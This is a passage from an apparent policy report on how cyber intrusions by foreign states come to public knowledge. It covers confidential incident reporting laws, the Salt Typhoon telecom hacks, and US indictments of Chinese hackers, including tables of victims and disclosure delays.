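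The Hive ransomware case suggests that confidentiality alone does not persuade most victims to report. After the FBI gained access to the gang's servers, it could compare the gang's list of victims with the reports it had received. FBI Director Christopher Wray said in January 2023 that only about 20% of the victims had reported to law enforcement. The rest could have gone to the FBI privately. These victims were attacked by criminals, though, and companies may behave differently when the intruder is a foreign state.

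About 72,000 defense contractors and subcontractors come under the DFARS clause, according to Poireault. PolicyRisk's *DoD Demands Cyber Incident Reports* (2026) summarizes a January 2026 notice in which the Defense Department expected 1,971 companies, under 3% of that total, to respond each year to a group of requirements that includes incident reports. The rest may have no incidents, fail to notice them or decide not to report them.

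The notice also lists about 16,000 expected responses a year. These include routine forms, such as statements about whether a company plans to use cloud computing, so the figure is not a count of intrusions. The average response takes 25 minutes, which is too little time to write a serious account of an intrusion.

CISA expects CIRCIA to produce over 200,000 reports by 2033, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Homeland Security Proposes Rule for Reporting of Cyber Incidents* (2024). Spread over eight years, that would be about 25,000 a year, or one for every 13 covered organizations. Even if the forecast proves right, it won't show that privacy persuades companies to report, because CIRCIA also makes reporting mandatory. None of these figures measures how many companies would have disclosed their incidents publicly if they could not report privately.

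Without confidential reporting, privately owned companies that have no duty to inform the public would probably stay silent about an intrusion more often than they would announce it. Their confidential reports therefore give the government information at little loss to the public. The risk to the public is greater with listed companies, mainly because of what the SEC might do. The banking associations that want to abolish Item 1.05 already cite their many confidential reports to federal agencies as a reason. If the SEC accepted that argument, confidential reports would replace public ones by law.

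### What the public is supposed to learn

CIRCIA requires CISA to issue unclassified public reports every quarter with "aggregated, anonymized observations, findings, and recommendations", according to the U.S. Code's *Title 6, Domestic Security*. CISA must also publish a yearly count of how often it has asked a company about an unreported incident or issued a subpoena. Once the rule takes effect, CISA will brief congressional leaders and two committees every month on the number of reports and the trends in them. Part of each briefing must be unclassified.

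These publications should help people follow common kinds of attack, such as the use of one software weakness against 50 hospitals. They would be much less informative about stolen weights, because so few companies train frontier models. If CISA reported a theft from one of five developers, reporters would call all five and would know the victim once the other four had denied it. To hide the company's identity, CISA might have to count the theft under a vague heading such as "loss of intellectual property". The monthly briefings could include more in a classified part, but the legislators could not repeat it.

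### The 2015 law on sharing threat information

Companies can also share technical warnings without reporting an incident. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits when they share "cyber threat indicators" with the government or each other. Examples include the address of a server that an intruder uses and a distinctive piece of the intruder's software. Participation is voluntary, and the law limits what federal agencies may do with the information.

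Sharing technical details of an intrusion is often the easiest way for a victim to help others while staying anonymous. A developer that found a spy in its network could send rival developers the addresses of the spy's servers without mentioning that the spy had copied its model weights. The rivals could search their own logs for those addresses the same day. The public would learn nothing, and the rivals might never learn how serious the intrusion had been.

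The law was due to expire in December 2026. In early November, three dozen business groups asked Congress to renew it for ten years (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*). On December 7, with the law apparently still in force, the White House told regulatory agencies to review their policies and encourage more "voluntary and proactive information sharing". Geller (2026, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*) attributed the order to worry that the government knows too little about growing threats. That worry is further evidence that legal protection has not been enough to make companies share.

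If the 2015 law expired, a developer's lawyers might want to review each warning before engineers sent it to a rival, which could delay the warning by hours or days while the intruder was still active. CIRCIA's duties and its protections for incident reports would remain in force, because CIRCIA is a separate law with no such expiry date.

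## Salt Typhoon and the partial public account of hacked telephone companies

Some of the largest American telephone companies first learned from a newspaper in 2024 that Chinese spies were breaking into their industry, even though carriers and federal agencies already had private channels for warning each other about hackers. The spies are known as Salt Typhoon. Microsoft uses "Typhoon" for hacking groups that it believes the Chinese government sponsors, and US agencies have adopted the label, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Salt Typhoon Hacks of Telecommunications Companies and Federal Response Implications* (2025). China denies responsibility. Two years later, the US government has not published a list of the hacked carriers, and carriers have apparently never told most of the customers whose call records the spies took.

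### What the hackers reached

The FBI and CISA (2024) said in a joint statement on November 13, 2024 that the hackers had stolen customers' call records and accessed the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. The statement said they had also copied some information that law-enforcement agencies had requested under court orders. Fortune (2024) reported that the call records showed the dates, times and recipients of calls and texts for a large number of customers, and that the hackers obtained recordings of calls and the contents of texts from a much smaller group.

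The court-ordered material matters most to counterintelligence. Federal law requires carriers to be able to tap a customer's line under a court order. A foreign service that can read a carrier's wiretap records may learn which of its own agents the FBI is listening to. The joint statement doesn't reveal whether the hackers learned this. The carriers can't fully explain it either, because surveillance orders usually forbid them to disclose the surveillance. A carrier could announce that hackers had reached its wiretap system, but it could not warn a particular customer that China might know about the tap on his phone. This is probably the only secrecy in the Salt Typhoon case that the law required.

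Federal authorities confirmed in October 2024 that the targets included presidential candidate Donald Trump, his running mate JD Vance, and people associated with Kamala Harris (Madhani 2024, *White House says at least 8 U.S. telecom firms*). Anne Neuberger, then the deputy national security adviser, said officials believed the hackers wanted to identify the owners of phones and then spy on "government targets of interest" (Tucker 2024, *Chinese hacking campaign hit a 9th U.S. telecom firm, White House says*). That helps explain why the hackers took the records of so many other people, most of them in the Washington area.

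A senior CISA official said that none of the hackers' methods appeared new or highly sophisticated, according to Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (2024). In The Record's *US adds 9th telecom company to list of known Salt Typhoon targets*, Neuberger said that a single administrator's account at one carrier had access to more than 100,000 routers, the machines that direct traffic through a network. She warned that the full scope might never be known because the hackers had erased their tracks and the companies had kept poor logs. Some gaps in the public account are therefore due to lost evidence rather than secrecy.

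### Who knew, and when

CISA staff found the first traces of Salt Typhoon on federal agencies' networks. Jen Easterly, who ran CISA at the time, said that combining this evidence with tips from industry allowed officials to respond to the intrusions at the carriers. A CISA official said in CyberScoop's *‘Whatever we did was not enough’* that none of the victims had detected the hackers themselves.

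| Date | What happened | Who told the public |
|---|---|---|
| Late spring 2024 | Federal officials start investigating | Nobody at the time |
| September 2024 | News breaks that Chinese hackers have entered several unnamed internet providers | *The Wall Street Journal* |
| October 5 | Verizon, AT&T and Lumen appear in print as victims, with the first report on the wiretap systems | *The Wall Street Journal* |
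| Late October | The FBI and CISA confirm that they are investigating | The two agencies |
| November 13 | The FBI and CISA describe what the hackers took | The two agencies |
| November | T-Mobile appears in print as a victim | *The Wall Street Journal* |
| December 3 | Officials say the hackers are still inside the networks and advise government staff to use encrypted calls and texts | The FBI and CISA |
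| December 4 | The count of hacked US carriers reaches at least eight | The White House |
| December 27 | The count reaches nine | The White House |
| 2025 | The worldwide total of targeted organizations passes 600, in more than 80 countries | The FBI |

The *Journal* reported every early development before the government did. SecurityWeek's *China's Salt Typhoon Hacked AT&T, Verizon* distinguishes the newspaper's September report, which named no companies, from its October one. The October report relied on people familiar with the matter, according to the Reuters summary in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *WSJ* (2024). Members of Congress relied on the newspaper in turn, and the House Select Committee on the CCP (2024) began its October 10 letter to the chief executives of Verizon, AT&T and Lumen with the *Journal* article.

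The agencies and the carriers disagree about how well the private warnings worked. In their first joint statement, the FBI and CISA said that once the FBI identified specific malicious activity, they "immediately notified affected companies". An industry source told CyberScoop that large companies were upset to hear of the campaign first from the *Journal*. The CISA official conceded the agency was "certainly apologetic" about this, but said the government has to check its evidence before telling a company that it is a victim. The official also said some published reports were wrong.

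Both accounts can be true. An agency may call every victim on the day it identifies them and still leave other carriers unaware that anyone is attacking the industry. By late September officials were notifying victims every day, and a former official was stunned that more companies kept turning up that had been hacked without knowing it. If the agencies made a mistake, it was to concentrate on confirmed victims when they could have sent a general warning to every carrier. Officials learned of the ninth carrier only after they had told companies which techniques to look for, so a wider warning did lead to a victim that investigators had missed. It is unclear how much earlier they could have given that warning. They had been investigating for about six months when CISA (2024) and its partners published advice for carriers on December 3, and they still did not know the full extent of the campaign.

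After the news broke, officials from several agencies began calling the carriers at once. The industry source compared the officials to "puppies piling on". Each call took time from the engineers who were trying to remove the hackers.

The totals in the press also measure different things, so the rise from nine to 600 doesn't show how many more telephone companies were hacked. The White House counted nine American telecommunications companies in which officials had confirmed a breach. CyberScoop's 2025 figure of about 80 hacked firms isn't limited to American carriers. The FBI's 600 were organizations that the group had targeted, some of which may have kept the hackers out.

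### How the carriers came to be named

The FBI and CISA did not name a carrier in either of their joint statements. On December 3, officials would not say how many carriers were affected. The White House gave a number the next day but did not name the carriers, and it did not identify the ninth carrier either. Profit's *US adds 9th telcom to list of companies hacked* attributes the names of Verizon, AT&T and Lumen to officials, but the October reports cite only unnamed sources.

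AT&T and Verizon acknowledged the campaign in December, at least two months after the *Journal* named them. Total Telecom quotes AT&T as saying it had "no activity by nation-state actors in our networks" and Verizon as saying it had "contained the activities associated with this particular incident". Both companies reassured customers about the present without explaining what the hackers had taken, and their claims were hard to check. On December 4, Neuberger had said that none of the affected companies had fully removed the hackers. On December 27, she said she would be more confident that they were gone once carriers had adopted minimum security practices.

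T-Mobile has been more forthcoming, perhaps because its account is more favorable. Investigators believed the hackers had spent at least eight months in American telecom networks, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *PRC cyber-espionage campaign penetrates US telecom infrastructure*, which also cites the *Journal*'s report that T-Mobile was a victim. T-Mobile told Axios' *Codebook* (2024) that its only potential exposure came through another company's wired network and it had quickly stopped the threat.

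The public learned only in August 2026 how T-Mobile expelled the hackers. After months of searching for suspicious activity, T-Mobile's security chief, Jeff Simon, and three colleagues cut the cable of a compromised system at a data center in Bellevue, Washington, according to SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026). If T-Mobile found the hackers on its own, the CISA official who said that no victim had done so was either wrong or not counting T-Mobile as a victim. SC Media also lists Charter, Windstream and Viasat among the hacked companies, bringing the number of American companies named in the press to at least seven.

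### No sign of an SEC delay

Nothing public shows that any carrier used the SEC's national-security delay for Salt Typhoon. The two delay determinations that AT&T revealed in July 2024 concerned criminals' theft of its call records from Snowflake. None of the carriers appears to have filed an Item 1.05 report about Salt Typhoon. The Congressional Research Service's account of the federal response, updated in January 2025, has no mention of such a filing or of a delay.

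The carriers may have decided that the intrusion was not material. The hackers did not interrupt service or demand money, and customers had little reason to leave Verizon for AT&T when the same group had hacked both. A carrier could therefore have argued that its profits were safe, although investors might have wanted to know that a foreign government could reach its wiretap system. A carrier can usually describe its cyber risks in its annual report without saying when an intrusion happened or how many customers it affected.

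A carrier could also have obtained a delay and never filed, but a delay would have protected little after October 5, because the hackers could read the names of three victims in the newspaper. There is no public evidence that the government informally asked the carriers for a delay either. On the available record, their silence toward investors looks like a choice the materiality test allowed.

### The customers nobody called

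The FBI contacted the people whose calls or texts the hackers had obtained, many of whom worked in government or politics. Officials said it was up to the carriers to notify the much larger group who had lost only call records, Fortune reported. Techdirt's *AT&T, Verizon Fail To Inform Customers About Major Salt Typhoon Hack* quotes an NBC report from December 2024 that the hackers had accessed the records of more than a million people. The FBI had no plans to alert those people, and industry sources said AT&T and Verizon had not contacted most of them.

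In December 2023 the FCC adopted a "harm-based notification trigger", which excuses a carrier from notifying customers if it can reasonably determine that harm is unlikely. Kowatek's *AT&T, Verizon aren’t notifying most victims of Chinese call-records hack*, a repost of an Ars Technica article, explains that the FCC's list of harms includes physical harm, identity theft and the potential for blackmail.

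A carrier could argue that Chinese intelligence was looking for officials and had no interest in the other customers whose records it swept up. That is probably right for most of the million people, but it is much less convincing for a defense engineer who has been calling a divorce lawyer or an addiction clinic, because call records alone can expose him to blackmail. The carrier has the records but may not know which of its customers are engineers with secrets to protect. The FBI is more likely to know, but it left these notices to the carriers.

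### The argument over encrypted calls

Officials gave several reasons for restraint. They had to verify who the victims were before telling them, and they did not know the scope of the intrusion. The FBI and CISA said in their November 13 statement that they expected their understanding to grow. Neuberger argued that the hackers seemed interested in a relatively small group, so only a small number of Americans had the contents of their calls and texts stolen. That is a reason to warn those people privately, as the FBI did. Officials don't appear to have said publicly that they wanted to keep watching the hackers, though the usual reasons for not alerting a spy could have applied until the *Journal*'s first article.

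The critics' best answer is that everyone else could have protected themselves if officials had told them how. When two people use an end-to-end encrypted app, only their phones can decode the conversation. The carrier handles it as ordinary internet data and doesn't make its usual record of who called whom. A spy inside the carrier's network would get neither the words nor the call log, but might still learn roughly where the phones were.

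On December 3, about six months after the investigation began, officials advised government employees to switch to encrypted calls and texts. Decipher's *Government, Private Sector Officials Mull Telecom Security Woes* (2025) reports that FBI officials gave the same advice to Americans in general. If a Senate aide had called a confidential source in July, mid-October and mid-November, advice in June could have protected all three calls and advice on October 5 could have protected two, but the December 3 advice would have come too late for any of them.

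The officials can reasonably defend not warning the public over the summer, because they knew little and a sudden FBI appeal to stop using ordinary telephone calls would have made the hackers wonder what the bureau had found. That defense does not apply after October 5, because the *Journal* had already alerted the hackers. A general recommendation to use encrypted apps would have given away very little during the next 59 days, which included a presidential election.

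Earlier advice would have had only limited benefit, though. Encryption can't recover records that a spy has already copied, and it works only if both people use the app. Some people will also have drawn their own conclusions from the newspaper. But an aide might have had trouble persuading a senator to change his habits because of an anonymously sourced article, and an official warning would have helped.

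### What stayed closed, and who kept it closed

Government agencies and carriers have each withheld part of the story.

| What the public lacks | Who withheld it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An official list of hacked carriers | The White House, the FBI and CISA | The press has named at least seven companies |
| Notice to people who lost only call records | Mainly the carriers, after the FBI left it to them | Most have apparently received none |
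| The review board's findings | The government, which removed the board's members | The board never reported |
| Mandiant's assessments of AT&T and Verizon | The two carriers, according to Senator Maria Cantwell | Apparently still private |
| CISA's 2022 report on telecom security | CISA | Public since November 2026, with redactions |
| Details of the security improvements that the FCC relied on in 2025 | The carriers and the FCC | Apparently still private |

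The Cyber Safety Review Board was the body most likely to produce a full account. The president had created it to examine major cyber incidents and the government's response to them, much as federal investigators study plane crashes. It had already reported on a 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's email service. Axios reported that the board's first meeting on Salt Typhoon was scheduled for December 6, 2024. In January 2025 the Trump administration removed all of the board's members, and the investigation stopped after about six weeks.

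Jamil Jaffer, who had served on the board, told CyberScoop he would have pushed it to look closely at "what the government knew when". A board report could have settled whether the agencies notified carriers as quickly as they claimed. The House Homeland Security Committee began its own inquiry, and Representative Andrew Garbarino, a subcommittee chairman, said the information Congress received "was not timely". In a Senate hearing a year after the intrusions became public, Senator Ben Ray Luján said there was "still a lot we do not know" about the damage (Senate Commerce Committee, *Signal Under Siege*, 2026).

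Mandiant reviewed the networks of both AT&T and Verizon after the intrusion, and private companies hold its assessments. Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, asked the carriers in June 2025 for documents to support their claims that the hackers were gone. In early 2026 she wrote to the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, that both had refused. She added that they had "apparently intervened to block Mandiant" from cooperating with her, which was an inference on her part. None of the three companies had commented publicly when Total Telecom reported the letter.

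AT&T and Verizon might fear that the assessments would show other hackers where to look, or help customers sue. Senators could address the first concern by reading the assessments in private, as they do classified documents. The second is a reason for a company to keep quiet, but it is unrelated to national security. As a member of the minority party, Cantwell can't normally force companies to hand over documents on her own. She asked Cruz to call the two chief executives to testify, but there is no sign that they have testified.

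In June 2022, before Salt Typhoon was discovered, a report that CISA had commissioned from outside experts found "major structural vulnerabilities" in American telecom networks, which it said "can be readily compromised from anywhere in the world". CISA kept the report from the public for four years and resisted pressure from Congress to publish it, according to *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026). The report was unclassified, and CISA had shared it with federal agencies and some members of Congress. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a research and advocacy group, requested it in 2024, sued in 2025 and published a redacted copy on November 19, 2026.

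The report, *U.S. Telecommunications Security 2022*, covers Signaling System 7 (SS7), an old protocol that telephone networks use to communicate with each other, and a newer protocol called Diameter. EPIC argues that the report's existence proves the government has known since at least 2022 that attackers were exploiting weaknesses in these protocols.

Senator Ron Wyden, whose office received a briefing on the findings in 2023, said that prompt publication would have given Congress "ample time" to require security standards and so prevent the Salt Typhoon hacks. This is doubtful. Two former officials told Gallagher that the hackers did not get in through SS7, though one said they used it for some early reconnaissance. Congress would also have had less time than Wyden suggests. In December 2024 a senior official believed that the hacks had begun at least a year or two earlier, so legislators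 would have had at most 18 months, and perhaps only six, to pass a law and make carriers comply.

Publication would have been more useful to telephone users. Anyone who read in 2022 that a foreign spy could reach American networks from anywhere would have had a reason to start using encrypted calls before Congress acted or anyone discovered a particular intruder. CISA could have removed the technical details that might help an attacker, as it eventually did.

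### The FCC's reversal and the bills of 2026

In January 2025, near the end of the Biden administration, the FCC ruled that a 1994 wiretap law requires carriers to secure their networks. Its chair had also proposed requiring carriers to certify every year that they had an up-to-date plan for managing cyber risks. Under new leadership, the FCC reversed the ruling in late November 2025, calling it "unlawful and ineffective". It said the carriers had demonstrated a "strengthened cybersecurity posture" during months of talks but, as Decipher noted, gave no specifics.

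Robert Mayer of USTelecom, the carriers' trade association, defended the reversal at the Senate hearing in December. He argued that attackers change their methods faster than regulators can write rules, that detailed requirements turn security into paperwork, and that a voluntary partnership encourages companies to report early and candidly. In his written statement, he added that carriers take part in classified briefings on a "biweekly cadence". Debra Jordan, a former head of the FCC's public safety bureau, answered that without some way to hold carriers accountable, "we don't really know what they're doing".

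Jordan's argument is stronger in the case of Salt Typhoon. A company can't report candidly on an intruder it hasn't noticed, and according to the CISA official, none of the victims had noticed this one. The classified briefings don't inform the public either, because the staff who attend can't repeat what they hear. But Mayer is right that a rule would not have guaranteed security. A former senior official made the same point to CyberScoop, noting that hackers also break into heavily regulated companies.

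Federal officials have repeatedly warned that Salt Typhoon remains a threat. In August 2026 a House investigation found that three Chinese state-owned telecom companies had kept equipment, data center space or network connections in the United States despite years of federal restrictions. *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that one of the companies' networks appeared in routes to servers that Salt Typhoon used. Internet traffic crosses many companies' networks, so this alone doesn't prove that the Chinese company helped the hackers.

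Starks (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity*, reported that Cruz and Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill on September 24, 2026. It would create a group of officials, carriers and outside experts to write security practices for the industry. Carriers could choose whether to follow the practices and whether to let outside assessors certify their compliance. The practices would "focus solely" on finding, preventing and repairing intrusions and weaknesses, so they would not cover telling customers. Even if the bill had become law on the day of its introduction, the group would have had until March 2028 to finish its work, three and a half years after the *Journal*'s first article.

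## Indictments that revealed state intrusions years later

The government has never listed the carriers that Salt Typhoon hacked, but the victims of some earlier Chinese campaigns became known when the Justice Department charged the hackers. An indictment, a grand jury's formal accusation, often describes which computers the defendants entered, when, and what they took. Such charges have usually come years after the thefts, and most have not named the private companies that were hacked.

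### Sealing, unsealing and naming

Under Rule 6(e)(4) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, a magistrate judge can order secrecy for a grand jury indictment, which lasts until the authorities are holding the defendant or a court has freed him to await trial. The clerk of the court then has to seal the indictment, and nobody may reveal that it exists except as needed to obtain or carry out a warrant or summons.

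Prosecutors usually want an indictment sealed so that the defendant doesn't learn of the charges and flee. Some federal districts routinely seal all indictments at first, according to a Federal Judicial Center publication quoted in Federal Tax Crimes' *Sealed Indictments* (2012). A judge may also seal one to protect a witness, as in the case summarized in Punch and Jurists' *U.S. v. Balsam* (2000). The Fifth Circuit (1993), the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, allowed sealing for "any legitimate prosecutorial objective". Such an objective is much easier to show than the substantial risk required to delay an investor filing.

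The seal also binds more people than ordinary grand jury secrecy, which leaves witnesses free to talk. If an FBI agent told a hacked company about a sealed indictment, the company could not reveal the charges, but it could still announce the intrusion because the seal covers only the indictment.

A hacker who lives in Shanghai may never be arrested, so prosecutors have to decide how long to wait. They can keep the indictment sealed in the hope that he travels to a country that will arrest him, or they can ask the judge to unseal it, which alerts him but lets the government publicly accuse him and his employers.

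Unsealing an indictment can also make investigators lose track of the hackers. The Justice Department's *United States of America v. Zhu Hua* (2018), the indictment of two alleged members of a Chinese group called APT10, describes two of the group's reactions to publicity. In February 2007 InfraGard, a partnership between the FBI and American businesses, published a list of internet domains that APT10 was using, and the group soon abandoned them. After a private security firm published a similar report in April 2017, the group switched to new domains and new versions of its malware.

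Prosecutors draft the indictment, so in practice they decide whether to name a victim. They must tell the defendant clearly what he is accused of, but "Victim A", with a date and a description, is usually enough. Federal law gives crime victims a right to respect for their privacy, and a company can ask prosecutors to leave its name out. The Justice Department has its own reason to agree, since companies might stop calling the FBI if reporting an intrusion led to unwanted publicity.

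### The five officers of Unit 61398

On May 1, 2014, a grand jury in western Pennsylvania indicted five officers of Unit 61398, a part of the Chinese army that specialized in intercepting communications. The court unsealed the charges on May 19. They were the first the United States had brought against state employees for this kind of hacking, and the prosecutors named all six victims. The Justice Department's indictment, *United States of America v. Wang Dong* (2014), contains the following allegations, which no court has tested because none of the five has stood trial.

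| Victim | When the hackers got in | What they took |
|---|---|---|
| Alcoa, an aluminum company | 2008, with deceptive emails in February and a theft in June | At least 2,907 emails and about 863 attachments, some of them about a deal with a Chinese state-owned company |
| U.S. Steel | February 2010 | Names and descriptions of more than 1,700 computers, including some that controlled entry to its buildings |
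| Westinghouse, a designer of nuclear power plants | 2010 to 2012 | Specifications for a plant's pipes, and executives' emails about business with China, at least 1.4 gigabytes in all |
| United Steelworkers, a labor union | At least four times between 2010 and 2012 | Emails among senior staff about trade strategy |
| Allegheny Technologies (ATI), a maker of specialty metals | April 2012 | Usernames and passwords of at least 7,000 employees |
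| SolarWorld, a maker of solar panels | May to September 2012 | Thousands of emails and files about its cash flow, production costs and trade litigation |

The intrusions coincided with the victims' dealings with China. The hackers stole ATI's passwords the day after its joint venture with a Chinese state-owned company held a board meeting in Shanghai. About two weeks before a preliminary ruling in a trade case over steel pipes, they sent U.S. Steel employees an email that appeared to come from the chief executive. They took spreadsheets from SolarWorld while it was accusing Chinese manufacturers of selling below cost. The spreadsheets would have shown a Chinese competitor how long SolarWorld could survive a financial shock.

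Prosecutors used these coincidences to argue that the officers were stealing for Chinese companies, which the United States distinguishes from ordinary spying between governments. They may have named the victims because the names make this argument clearer. An anonymous "steel company" in a well-known dispute over pipes would have been easy to identify anyway. MIT Technology Review's *Cyber-Espionage Nightmare* (2015) described the case as a source of details that companies would rather keep private.

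The public waited about two years to learn of the SolarWorld thefts and about six to learn of the one at Alcoa. The indictment was sealed for only 18 days of that time. The campaign itself was already public, because Mandiant had publicly accused Unit 61398 in February 2013. According to the indictment, the hackers changed the registration details of several of their domains within days of Mandiant's report.

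### What the listed companies had told investors

Claims Journal (2014) found that Alcoa, ATI and U.S. Steel, all listed in the United States, had not reported these thefts to investors. The four-day disclosure deadline did not exist yet. The SEC's staff had advised companies in 2011 that a theft of intellectual property could be material, but let them decide whether it was.

Alcoa's spokeswoman said that "to our knowledge, no material information was compromised", and ATI's spokesman said the company had found "no material incident". U.S. Steel declined to comment. None of the three said the government had asked it to keep quiet, so on the public record, the companies themselves chose not to disclose the intrusions.

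In its annual report for 2013, Alcoa had acknowledged past attacks "in which information was taken" and said they had not materially affected its finances. Investors could not have learned from this disclosure that the suspects were Chinese army officers or that the stolen emails discussed a major acquisition.

Attorney General Eric Holder did not necessarily contradict the companies when he called the range of stolen secrets "significant", because he was speaking of all six victims, and the most valuable secrets came from two that did not file their own reports with the SEC. Westinghouse was mostly owned by Toshiba of Japan, and the hacked SolarWorld companies were subsidiaries of a German company. Six-year-old emails about a finished deal could well have been immaterial to a company as large as Alcoa.

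ATI's explanation is harder to accept without more evidence. The hackers stole the passwords of almost the entire workforce, and stolen passwords are valuable mainly for what a thief can do with them later. In the month after the theft, several of ATI's infected computers contacted the hackers' server at least three more times. ATI could judge the incident immaterial only if it knew what the hackers had done with their access. Jacob Olcott, a security consultant who had led a congressional review of the subject, told Claims Journal that investors should ask whether the companies had carried out a documented damage assessment. Neither Alcoa nor ATI described one in its public statement.

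The companies may also have learned of the damage late. A Westinghouse spokeswoman said the company had just learned about the allegations, according to TribLIVE's *Cybercrime case names U.S. Steel, Westinghouse, Alcoa as victims*. She may have meant the charges rather than the thefts. The indictment doesn't record when any of the six victims discovered it had been hacked, so outsiders can't tell how much of the delay passed before the companies knew.

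### APT10 and the service providers

In the APT10 case, prosecutors named the alleged hackers but left reporters to identify the victim companies. The grand jury's sealed indictment of Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong is dated December 17, 2018, and the court unsealed it three days later. Prosecutors alleged that the two men worked with a regional office of China's Ministry of State Security and that their group had been breaking into American networks since about 2006.

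From 2014 the group concentrated on managed service providers, which run other companies' computer systems remotely. By stealing a provider's administrative passwords, the hackers could enter its clients' networks, including machines where they had never installed malware. Prosecutors said the group had reached clients in at least 12 countries through one provider with offices in New York.

The indictment names several public bodies, including two NASA centers and the Navy, which lost the personal details of more than 100,000 people. It also names Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, where Stoll had watched an intruder three decades earlier. It identifies private victims only by descriptions such as "a mining company" and "a biotechnology company".

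Two of the hacked providers lost that anonymity on the day of the unsealing, when Reuters (2018), citing five sources, identified them as Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) and IBM. The story appeared about half an hour before the stock market closed, according to CRN's *HPE, IBM Among The MSPs Breached By Chinese Hackers*. Six months later, Stubbs, Menn and Bing (2019), in *Inside the West’s failed fight against China’s ‘Cloud Hopper’ hackers*, named six more: Fujitsu, Tata Consultancy Services, NTT Data, Dimension Data, Computer Sciences Corporation and DXC Technology. They also named clients including the telecom manufacturer Ericsson and Huntington Ingalls, which builds nuclear submarines for the Navy. Computing reported that a later *Wall Street Journal* investigation added the providers CGI and Tieto.

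Hewlett Packard, HPE's predecessor, first found malicious code on one of its servers in 2012, and outside experts traced the infections back to at least January 2010. The public learned of the problem from a news agency about six years after the company did.

This secrecy appears to have come mainly from the companies involved rather than the government. Stubbs and colleagues, who interviewed 30 people and read hundreds of pages of internal documents, found that officials often kept details from the public at the urging of the corporate victims. Providers withheld information from their own clients because they feared lawsuits and bad publicity. Two former HPE employees said managers had warned them not to tell Sabre, a travel-reservation company, everything they knew about the intrusion into machines that served it. Jeanette Manfra, a senior cybersecurity official, said the government had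 asked providers to notify their customers. "We can't force their hand," she told Reuters.

In this case, a federal agency wanted more disclosure, at least to the affected clients, and some companies refused. The indictment did not name the providers, which allowed those companies to keep withholding the information. A client that had heard nothing from its provider could not tell from the charges whether it should start searching its own network.

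### The contractors charged in 2025

Three sets of charges unsealed in 2025 concerned private hackers who allegedly worked for, or sold to, the Chinese government. In the first, prosecutors accused employees of the company i-Soon of hacking for Chinese security agencies from about 2016 to 2023. i-Soon billed the agencies between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into, according to the Justice Department's *10 Chinese Nationals Charged With Large-Scale Hacking Of U.S. And International Victims*. The department named public-sector victims, such as the Defense Intelligence Agency and the New York State Assembly, but described the private ones without naming them.

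One of those descriptions was of a New York newspaper opposed to the Chinese Communist Party. The Epoch Times, which fits that description, said the same day that it had been a victim, according to NTD's *US Charges 12 Chinese Hackers, Intelligence Officials for Massive Hacking Campaign* (2025). Some of i-Soon's activities were already known because someone had leaked its internal files in February 2024, according to The Record's *US charges Chinese nationals in cyberattacks on Treasury, dissidents and more*.

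On the same day in March, a court in Washington unsealed two indictments against Yin Kecheng and Zhou Shuai, whom investigators linked to the group APT27. The Justice Department's *United States of America v. Yin Kecheng*, which charges both men, covers seven victims labeled A to G, including a defense contractor, a law firm, a county government and a think tank. Its docket number dates from 2023 and the grand jury was sworn in in March 2023, so the charges stayed sealed for at least 14 months and possibly for almost two years. This is the only one of these cases where sealing clearly caused a large part of the delay.

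This case is also unusual because investigators have revealed when they heard of one of the intrusions. In July 2021 somebody notified the Navy's criminal investigators of a break-in at an aerospace company with defense contracts, and the company let them copy its affected servers, according to NCIS's *Joint Investigation Leads to Indictments of Chinese Nationals for Computer Hacking Campaign* (2025). The public heard about the case 44 months later and still doesn't know the company's name. Criminal investigations have no equivalent of the 120-day limit on delayed investor filings, because they don't require anyone to inform the public. The company may have told its investors or customers in the meantime, but nobody can check without knowing its name.

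The third case shows how sealing an indictment can help police arrest a suspect abroad. Italian police arrested Xu Zewei on July 3, 2025, at the request of the United States, and on July 8 the Justice Department announced that his indictment had been unsealed. Prosecutors say he stole COVID-19 research from an American university in February 2020 and later took part in the Hafnium campaign, which exploited flaws in Microsoft's email software. If prosecutors had published the charges while he was in China, he would have had good reason to stay there.

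Italy extradited Xu to the United States in April 2026. FDD's *Conducts Rare Extradition of Alleged Chinese Cyber Spy* (2026) notes that accused Chinese state hackers rarely reach an American court. Xu pleaded not guilty and maintains that Italy arrested the wrong man, according to Cluley's *Alleged Silk Typhoon hacker extradited to the United States to face charges* (2026).

| Case | First alleged intrusion | Unsealed | Lag | Did prosecutors name the victims? |
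|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 61398 | 2008, at Alcoa | May 2014 | About 6 years | Yes, all six |
| APT10 | About 2006 | December 2018 | About 12 years | Public bodies only |
| i-Soon | About 2016 | March 2025 | About 9 years | Public bodies only |
| Yin and Zhou (joint indictment) | June 2019 | March 2025 | Almost 6 years | No |
| Xu and Hafnium | February 2020 | July 2025 | About 5 years | No |

The lags measure how long the charges took, and the campaigns had often become public earlier. Microsoft disclosed the Hafnium campaign in March 2021, more than four years before the court unsealed Xu's indictment. Security firms and government agencies had been warning about APT10's attacks on service providers since 2017. The Treasury disclosed its own breach in late 2024, a few months before the charges described in *12 Chinese hackers and officials charged by U.S. prosecutors* (Tucker and Kang,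 2025). In most of these cases, the indictment added suspects' names and details of particular thefts to what was already public.

### A Google engineer and 95 days

The best-known prosecution for stealing AI technology moved much faster, but it involved an employee rather than a hack. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, had legitimate access to confidential files about the chips and software in the company's AI data centers. According to his indictment, he began copying them in May 2022. He pasted their contents into a note-taking program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those to a personal account, which helped him avoid detection. The charges did not involve a model's weights.

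| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2022 | Ding starts copying files |
| December 2, 2023 | Google detects an upload that he made while in China |
| January 6, 2024 | The FBI searches his home |
| March 6, 2024 | Agents arrest him, and the Justice Department announces the charges |
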